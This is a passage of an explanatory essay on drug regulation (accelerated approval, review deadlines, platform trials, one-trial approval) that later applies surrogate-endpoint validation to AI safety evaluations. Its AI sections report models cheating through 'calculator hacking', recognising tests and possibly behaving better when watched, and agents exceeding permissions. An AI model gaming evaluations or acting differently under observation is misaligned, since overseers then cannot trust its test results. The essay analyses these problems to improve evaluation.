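ICER, a non-profit organisation that assesses the value of treatments, wants the FDA to publish, before it approves a drug, how much it expects patients' health to improve for a given change in the surrogate, and how soon. If a confirmatory trial failed, the agency would publish a report on what had gone wrong, so that companies working on similar drugs could learn from it. Confidentiality rules limit what the FDA can disclose, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

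Kaltenboeck and colleagues also propose that the FDA:

- rate the uncertainty behind each accelerated approval
- ask its outside advisers about every one of them
- reserve the route for diseases that shorten life by more than a set amount.

Doctors would need patients' informed consent before prescribing the drugs, and insurers would pay no more than the expected benefit is worth. The report acknowledges that insurers could use a poor rating as a reason to refuse coverage, and that nobody currently pays doctors for the time proper consent would take.

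ICER (2026) also wants procedures to re-examine or end approvals that still lack confirmatory evidence. An automatic expiry date could be especially useful. The FDA now has to build a case for removing a drug while the company keeps selling it. With an expiry date, the company would have to justify an extension, so it would no longer benefit from delay. The FDA would still need to grant extensions where a disease is very rare or a trial is nearly finished.

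The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include Eli Lilly, Biogen and Johnson & Johnson, replied that research shows accelerated approval is "largely working as intended", according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The council said the overall benefits outweigh the risks.

There is evidence for this view. Half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2021 became regular approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Merck says accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

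But a group of drugs can do good on average even if some of them do harm. Oxbryta, a sickle cell drug, received accelerated approval in 2019. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after data showed that patients taking it had more deaths and more of the painful crises that the disease causes. The benefits of Keytruda don't justify keeping a drug like Oxbryta on sale for longer than it takes to discover the harm.

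When confirmation is slow, patients can also lose the time that early approval was meant to save. One insurer, Independence Blue Cross, announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. Osimertinib received regular approval 16 months after its accelerated approval, so under that policy its early approval would not have helped patients. Such blanket refusals seem to be uncommon, and studies suggest that insurers restrict drugs mainly because of their price.

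## Overlapping trials and speeding up the regulator's review

Accelerated approval saves time by changing what a trial measures, but regulators and companies can also save time while measuring the same outcome. They can review applications faster, test several drugs against one comparison group, or start one phase before the last has finished. In 2020 a British trial took 89 days to show that a cheap steroid reduces deaths among severely ill COVID-19 patients. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In February 2026 two FDA leaders announced that one main trial would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. That could also save time, but a useless drug is 40 times as likely to pass one trial as two.

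### User fees and review deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers and often took more than two years to decide on a drug application. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million if it includes clinical data. The FDA spends much of the money on reviewers. In return, it agreed to aim for a decision on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. It later cut the standard target to ten months. For new molecules, the review period now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a standard review takes about a year from submission.

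The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The extra staff probably mattered more than where the money came from. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and other colleagues found in 2003 that approvals became faster as the FDA's staff grew, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

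The FDA can meet its deadline by either approving or refusing a drug, and companies pay the fee either way. But fees now cover most of the cost of drug review, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, so the agency depends on the companies it regulates.

### Whether deadlines led to unsafe approvals

A reviewer who still has doubts as the deadline approaches can approve the drug, refuse it or miss the deadline. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked at whether deadline pressure had led to mistakes. They found that FDA decisions bunched just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

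| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a version of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because few drugs had these problems. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant link. Carpenter's team corrected the data and stood by its main conclusion. In a larger 2012 analysis with other colleagues, Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

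An independent 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues helps separate review speed from deadline pressure. It followed 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems seen in other drugs, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those reviewed more slowly. Difficult applications may take longer, which would explain part of both results. Even so, the pattern suggests that a fast review is less worrying than one that finishes close to its deadline.

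Faster review has also had large benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. A regulator can keep most of that benefit and still let reviewers extend a deadline when they have a specific unanswered question. The FDA can already extend its deadline by three months when a company submits major new data during the review.

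### Priority and rolling review

Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. The company submits the same evidence, but the FDA assigns more resources to the application. Brown and colleagues found that it saves 103 days, which is a short time compared with the years that trials take.

In a rolling review, the company sends each part of its application as soon as it is ready. Reviewers can read the laboratory and manufacturing data while the last patients are still in the trial. The official clock usually starts only when the final part arrives, so published review times can leave out work the FDA did earlier. In 2018, for example, the FDA approved wider use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali less than a month after the formal application, because its reviewers had already begun analysing the main trial data.

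In September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a pilot that extends rolling review to the paperwork companies must submit before they first test a drug in people. Research institutions will help companies prepare the paperwork, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives. This should let reviewers find problems before the formal 30-day review, when a serious problem would put the trial on hold.

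### One comparison group for several drugs

Five separate drug trials, each with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 in a comparison group, need 10,000 patients. If the five drugs share one comparison group of 1,000, testing them takes 6,000. A *platform trial* works this way, and researchers can add a new drug or drop a failed one without setting up another trial.

RECOVERY was a platform trial of treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. They kept the work for hospitals to a minimum. Doctors entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to either usual care alone or usual care plus one of the treatments. Staff later filled in one short form, and the researchers used national records to help find out who had died.

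On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a steroid doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths. They had compared 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 on usual care.

| Patients' condition on joining the trial | Died within 28 days on dexamethasone | Died within 28 days on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
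| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators who received it. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although the apparent harm could be due to chance. A trial of a few hundred patients could easily have missed the overall difference in deaths of 2.8 percentage points. By the end of June, RECOVERY had shown that two other widely used treatments, hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir, did not reduce deaths.

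RECOVERY had some advantages that most trials lack. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, and the outcome took only 28 days to measure. Doctors could also prescribe dexamethasone immediately because regulators had approved it long before. For a slow disease, a shared comparison group reduces the number of patients needed but doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

A shared comparison group also exposes every drug in a platform trial to the same errors. If the group does unusually badly, as the placebo group did in Makena's first trial, every drug will look better than it is.

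### How the COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months

Vaccine developers usually finish one trial phase, study the results and find money for the next phase before starting it. They build large-scale production only when success looks likely. Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped these steps.

| Date in 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence |
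| 23 April | First volunteers receive an experimental vaccine |
| 27 July | Combined phase II and III trial begins |
| 9 November | The companies announce the first effectiveness results |
| 20 November | They apply to the FDA |
| 2 December | The UK authorises the vaccine |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises it for emergency use |

The companies tested several versions of the vaccine in people, chose one in July and began the main trial within days. About 43,500 people took part, roughly half of them on placebo. The trial measured protection from illness, which was what people wanted from the vaccine. Eight people in the vaccine group developed COVID-19, compared with 162 on placebo, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

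Pfizer meanwhile manufactured doses that it would have had to throw away if the trial had failed. In July the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million, but only if the FDA authorised them. Other companies received government money in advance. The government promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion, but their first version produced too weak an immune response in older people, and the United States never authorised their vaccine. Manufacturing before a trial ends is one of the safest ways to save time, because a failure wastes money but doesn't put a bad product into use.

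The 11 months are not directly comparable with the median of 8.3 years for a new drug. Researchers already understood related coronaviruses, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trial had enough cases within months. If infections had been a tenth as common, reaching that number would have taken about ten times as long. Emergency authorisation also required less evidence than full approval, with a median of only two months' follow-up after the last dose. Full approval came in August 2021, 16 months after the first volunteers received a dose.

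Even a very large trial can't detect rare harms. If none of the roughly 21,700 people who receive a vaccine suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 7,000. In April 2021, 45 days after the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, US authorities paused its use. Of the roughly 6.8 million people vaccinated, six women had developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. A slower trial of the same size would almost certainly have missed the problem too, so the country depended on monitoring after authorisation to detect it.

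### What a second trial adds

The FDA historically expected two successful main trials, known as pivotal trials. A drug usually passes a trial if a result that good would occur no more than 2.5% of the time with a useless drug. A useless drug therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on both these figures and how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

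| Invented example | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drugs work, one trial | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 drugs work, two trials | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 drugs work, one trial | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 drugs work, two trials | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

Requiring two trials rejects a tenth of the effective drugs that would have passed one, but when most candidates don't work, requiring only one trial lets through far too many useless drugs.

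Since 1997, US law has let the FDA accept one trial with *confirmatory evidence*. To fully replace a second trial, that evidence would have to be as reliable as the trial, wrongly supporting only 1 in 40 useless drugs. Animal studies or a plausible account of how the drug works rarely meet that standard. There was also a plausible account of how the drugs that raised deaths in CAST would work. If a company chose to test a drug because it worked in animals, the animal results are already part of the reason to expect success, so using them as confirmatory evidence could count them twice.

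A stricter test in a single trial is another option. A trial that a useless drug would pass only 1 time in 1,600 matches two ordinary trials on this kind of error. To match their 81% chance of approving an effective drug as well, it needs about 1.6 times as many patients as one ordinary trial:

(3.23 + 0.88)² ÷ (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 1.6

The numbers in brackets are standard statistical multipliers for the two error rates. One strict trial would therefore need about 20% fewer patients than two ordinary ones combined. However, a flaw in its design could still produce a misleading result, and two trials with different designs are less likely to share a flaw.

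### The one-trial default

On 18 February 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial makes false positives much rarer, but argue that this mattered more when scientists understood less about how drugs work. Reviewers can now check whether a drug hits its biological target and whether its effects on different measurements are consistent. Two trials with poor comparison groups or badly chosen outcomes can still mislead, so Prasad and Makary would rather have reviewers concentrate on making one trial good. They also expect companies to save $30 million to $150 million for each trial they don't run.

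The FDA had already approved many drugs based on one pivotal trial. An analysis cited by BioPharma Dive found that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one. The share was 66% in 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Many of these drugs treat cancer or rare diseases, so the new default would matter most for common conditions such as diabetes or depression. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that even one large trial may not capture all the benefits and risks in such big groups of patients.

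The critics objected to how the policy was made as well as to its content. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asking what data the two men had used and whether they had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for years, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, was more sympathetic. He noted that in many of the large heart trials he had worked on, a single trial essentially met the two-trial statistical standard. But he wanted far more detail than a short article could give.

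Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, pointed out that companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, while under the new default the FDA would have to explain why it wasn't. He had worked on drugs that did well in their first study and worse in their second. Aducanumab's two conflicting trials are a public example. If Biogen had run only one, the FDA would have seen either a success or a failure, depending on which trial it was.

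Nobody seems to have measured how much time the one-trial default would save. Companies often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves more money than time.

Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad has also left the agency. In June the FDA published a draft guide that keeps much of their approach but asks more of the evidence. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two ways to win approval with one trial:

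- An ordinary trial can be enough if strong confirmatory evidence supports it. This would generally come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar approved drugs.
- If only early-phase evidence is available, the trial itself must be highly persuasive. It should measure something like survival, produce consistent results across different groups of patients and have little missing data.

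The guide also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, as in the lower half of the invented example. The FDA may ask for a second trial if the first left out some of the kinds of patients likely to take the drug or was too small to judge safety. It may accept more uncertainty for rare or deadly diseases.

Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA's revised draft guidance keeps one trial as the default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* concludes that the draft makes one trial a routine option but does not explicitly make it the default. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* argues that the FDA may still have to justify a second trial. The draft is not binding, and much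 will depend on how individual review teams apply it.

### National priority vouchers

Makary also tried to save time by shortening the review, without changing the trials. In June 2025 he announced vouchers that would cut the review from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting an urgent medical need or moving manufacturing to the United States. Each voucher applied to one product, and the company could not sell it (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The FDA used rolling review and more frequent contact with the company, and a council of officials took part in the decision.

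Some reviews did meet the target:

| Product | What the FDA reviewed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hernexeos, for lung cancer | Wider use of an approved drug | 44 days |
| Tecvayli with Darzalex, for multiple myeloma | New combination of approved drugs | 55 days |
| Bitopertin, for a rare disease that makes skin sensitive to sunlight | New drug | About four months, then rejected |

US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. compared the two cancer reviews with an earlier figure of 310 days. *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), from FactCheck.org, explains that 310 days was the 2025 average for new drug applications. Reviewers already knew the two cancer treatments, so these reviews would have been easier even without a voucher. A fair test would compare similar applications with and without vouchers, but nobody seems to have published one.

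RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". In BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, regulatory specialist Jama Pitman was particularly worried about drugs that rely on a surrogate endpoint, because two months seemed rushed for judging whether the surrogate predicts a benefit. The FDA did reject bitopertin, a voucher drug whose maker had applied for accelerated approval, so a voucher at least didn't guarantee success.

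The reviews' independence was a bigger problem. Companies couldn't tell how the FDA chose the products, and political appointees sat on the council that oversaw the reviews. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*, Sanofi reportedly asked to give up the voucher for its diabetes drug Tzield after a senior FDA official interfered in the review. An internal FDA memo later confirmed the interference.

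The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the products by November 2026, five of them after Makary left. But it had awarded no new vouchers since he left, and the council had stopped working, according to a Reuters investigation described in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Companies could still apply, but sources said their applications did not advance. The FDA said the programme was continuing. No law or regulation had set it up, so the agency could let it lapse without an announcement. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* reports that the nine products still waiting may return to ordinary review times.

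## Testing whether an AI evaluation can serve as a surrogate endpoint

When a company tests an AI model before release, it uses the results as a surrogate for how much harm the model will do in use, which it can't observe yet. Drug regulators check surrogates against a series of past trials, and the same method can work for AI. OpenAI has compared its forecasts of everyday misbehaviour with what happened after release. Most were fairly close, though one was too low by a factor of 21. The method is harder to apply to catastrophic harm because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a test against.

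### What a developer would have to measure

For an AI model, the surrogate might be the share of dangerous requests it refuses in a test, and the outcome might be how often people use the model to hurt someone. A developer needs to know whether changes that improve the test result also reduce harm, and by how much. A relationship between the two isn't enough to establish this, as the heart drugs in CAST showed.

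*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify, separates the question of whether an AI evaluation can serve as a surrogate endpoint from three others that people often confuse with it. To "ship" a change means to release it to users.

| What researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Automated and human grades for the same answers | Whether the automated grader is accurate |
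| Test scores and human preferences for different models | Whether the test ranks models as people do |
| The test result and the outcome for the same user | Whether a change affects the outcome only through what the test measures, as Prentice's fourth criterion requires |
| The effects of many past changes on the test and on the outcome | Whether the next change that improves the test result will also improve the outcome |

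Developers usually make the first two comparisons, but a decision to ship depends on the last. Even a test that meets Prentice's criteria can fail that comparison. Suppose every change raises the test score, and the score fully explains each change's effect on users. If higher scores mean better results for users after half of the changes and worse results after the other half, a higher score doesn't predict whether the next change will help.

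### A rule for shipping on test results alone

Schultzberg treats each change to an AI system as a trial. The change could be a new prompt, a different model or a new way of looking up information. For each past change, the company needs to know how much the test score moved and how much the outcome moved in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives some users the new version.

His example, which uses invented numbers, is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. In the test, an automated judge decides whether sampled replies solve the customer's problem. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is actually solved, with no handover to a human and no repeat contact within seven days.

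The company first has to correct for chance. Both effects are estimates, and random error in either makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the test × reliability of the A/B tests

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between changes. In the example, the true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and chance adds 1, so the test's reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. For the A/B tests, real differences and chance each contribute 0.09 to the variance, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A company that saw 0.24 might discard a useful test. The company can recover the true figure by subtracting the variance due to chance from each measure's variance before calculating R².

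This works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the company uses some of the same conversations for the evaluation and the A/B test, an unusual batch can distort both. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98.

The company can then predict a new change's effect on customers:

predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (gain in test score − 0.5)

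The typical error in this prediction is 0.216 percentage points. A gain of 2.94 points on the test predicts an improvement of 0.277 points for customers, which is 1.28 times the typical error. That leaves a 10% chance that the change does no good or does harm. If the company accepts a 10% risk, it gets this rule:

| Change in test score | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 2.94 points | Ship without an A/B test | 14% |
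| Anything in between | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| Loss of at least 3.02 points | Drop the change | 6% |

So even with a fairly good surrogate, the company avoids only one A/B test in five.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on real data from 183 experiments in which the media site Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline showed what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After the correction, R² was only 0.023. A headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship without an A/B test. The rule therefore required a test for every headline, as it should when the surrogate is poor. This result is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, since a clear headline may give people less reason to click.

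The rule can still fail in ways that more test questions won't fix. In one example, the automated judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version than from the old one, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25. Pooling different kinds of change can also mislead. Two kinds that each have an R² of zero can show an R² of 0.81 when pooled, if one kind does better on both measures. Comparing very different models is the extreme case, because a stronger model may do better on almost everything.

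Once a company ships changes on test results alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes. Schultzberg simulated a company whose biggest test gains stopped helping users, as might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The share of shipped changes that did no good rose to 31%, above the company's accepted limit of 10%. The A/B tests it was still running on borderline changes revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it shipped, it found the problem in 96% of simulations. These audits don't delay releases, because they run afterward. They serve much the same purpose as confirmatory trials, but continue for as long as the company uses the surrogate.

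All of this concerns ordinary product measures, such as clicks, revenue and solved problems. A company can tolerate being wrong about 10% of its headlines. It can also run the hundreds of A/B tests it needs. In simulations with a 5% limit, a fifth of companies exceeded the limit when they had 100 past changes to learn from, compared with 6% when they had 400. No frontier developer has released hundreds of comparable models, although smaller changes, such as updates to a safety filter, could supply more cases.

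### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a real check on a safety evaluation. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, studied its GPT-5 series. They took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the rates.

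Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently far more common than others, and even a forecast that every rate would stay the same would correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the three models, the simulation was not more accurate overall than that forecast, although it did better on 11 of the 20 categories.

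The simulation was much more useful when the rate of banned content did change. For kinds of content whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The number of cases was small, but this is direct evidence that a test built from difficult prompts can be a poor surrogate for ordinary use.

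The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Better engineering could reduce these differences.

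The outcome in this study is a bad reply, as judged by another OpenAI model. Nobody measured whether the replies hurt anyone. If the grader overlooked some kind of misbehaviour, it would have missed it both before and after release. The study therefore examines only part of the link between test results and real harm.

### How much a clean test result proves

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful answers in a test. How much this proves depends on how rare the harm is, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows with some simple arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, its chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without one is:

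0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A developer who sees 299 clean answers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 1%. The earlier figures for nuclear software tests and rare vaccine harms come from the same calculation.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass it with no harmful answers 59% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 harmless answers in a row, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

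Real test sets are also less informative than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, they would provide only as much information as about 274 independent prompts, which is too few to rule out even a 1% rate.

A better way to get more evidence is to use a test that separates safe and unsafe models more sharply. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the model then passes a test. The attack success rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

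| Test | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts, with harm rates of 1 in 1,000 (unsafe) and 1 in 2,000 (safe) | 59% | 77% | 44% |
| An expert attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| An expert attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones | 10% | 90% | 10% |

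The two expert attacks are equally good at breaking unsafe models, but a pass is much stronger evidence of safety in the last row because safe models usually pass and unsafe ones usually don't. A developer would need about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts to get the same evidence. Even five independent repeats of the less discriminating attack would provide slightly less. An attack's success rate, which developers often report, is therefore not enough to judge the test.

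Repeats count only if they are independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one attack. For a second, the developer would need a different expert to start from the beginning.

Testers also have to measure how often the attack works on each kind of model. Kaur recommends positive controls, which are reference models already known to have the dangerous capability. Almost no laboratory publishes results from such controls. Without those results, readers can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was weak.

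### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for already identified risks, 68% used only single exchanges, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which treat a rude answer and a dangerous one alike.

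Many benchmark scores have been described as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". A designer replaces the idea of safety with a list of prompts and then replaces the model's behaviour on those prompts with a number. Each replacement can weaken the link to harm, so halving a toxicity score, for instance, may not halve the harm users experience.

One partial remedy is to weight the results by how often people make each kind of request. In data that Yu and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests of the second kind are nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the expected rates of bad answers are about 1 per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate or toxicity. The calculation still assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts.

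A single score can also combine several unrelated things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public comparison of AI models. Four of its question sets seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Models passed 92–94% of the items in three of them, so those three can hardly distinguish between models. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

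The researchers then tested whether one general tendency to refuse could explain how 81 models did on HarmBench. When they hid a fifth of the results, three separate scores, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, predicted the hidden results better than any single score. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts are about copyright, so a developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by training it not to reproduce song lyrics, without changing whether it helps someone make a weapon.

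Better scores may also reflect general ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable overall. A better score may therefore not mean that anyone has reduced the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It mentions a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in use.

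Despite these criticisms, benchmarks are still useful. They can expose a bad model and, by Kaur's arithmetic, put an upper limit on the rate of common failures. But few come with the evidence a drug regulator would want before treating a surrogate as validated.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often tell a test from real use, and newer models tend to be better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of 413 tests from transcripts of 333 real conversations or coding sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score of 0.89, but developers have since released stronger models, so that figure may already be out of date.

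A model's output doesn't always show what the model has detected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

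A developer who counted only a model's spontaneous mentions of tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often that the results were unreliable.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested AI models that give instructions to simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% when it showed no suspicion. But the episodes also differed in other ways, so suspicion may not explain the gap. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a simulated test, decided that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language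 Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did.

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a rising recognition rate is worse for a surrogate than a constant one. Suppose two models both misbehave 40% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but 20% of the time in tests they do. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 50%, measured misbehaviour falls from 38% to 30% with no change in real use.

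| Invented example | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 38% | 40% |
| Newer model | 30% | 40% |

The newer model looks about a fifth safer but is no safer. If both models had recognised the same share of tests, the comparison would have been fair, though both results would have been too low.

OpenAI's simulated conversations avoid much of this problem because they begin with real users' messages. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The simulations help test for ordinary misbehaviour, but a sample of everyday conversations may not include anyone trying to build a weapon.

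### No past catastrophes to learn from

Schultzberg's method needs outcomes from many past changes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Random audits would not work either, because an audit could end up causing the catastrophe it was meant to detect. Researchers would have to validate a test against some other outcome and then argue that the result also applies to catastrophes.

One possibility is to compare test results with lesser incidents. Aviation investigators study minor accidents as well as crashes, and AI developers could record fraud, small-scale hacking and cases in which an AI agent exceeded its permissions. These happen often enough for the comparison, and OpenAI's study shows that a developer can make it.

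The comparison works best when the same safeguard prevents both the small harm and the large one. If a filter blocks requests for help with hacking, its record against petty criminals is some evidence of how well it would stop more ambitious ones. But a skilled attacker may behave differently, and a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high would cause no minor incidents. The HarmBench results are another reason for doubt, since even refusals of different kinds of request don't seem to reflect one underlying tendency.

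Errors also matter more when the outcome is severe. After release, OpenAI could correct a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21, but the same error in forecasting a catastrophe could mean expecting one every 100 years and having one about every five.

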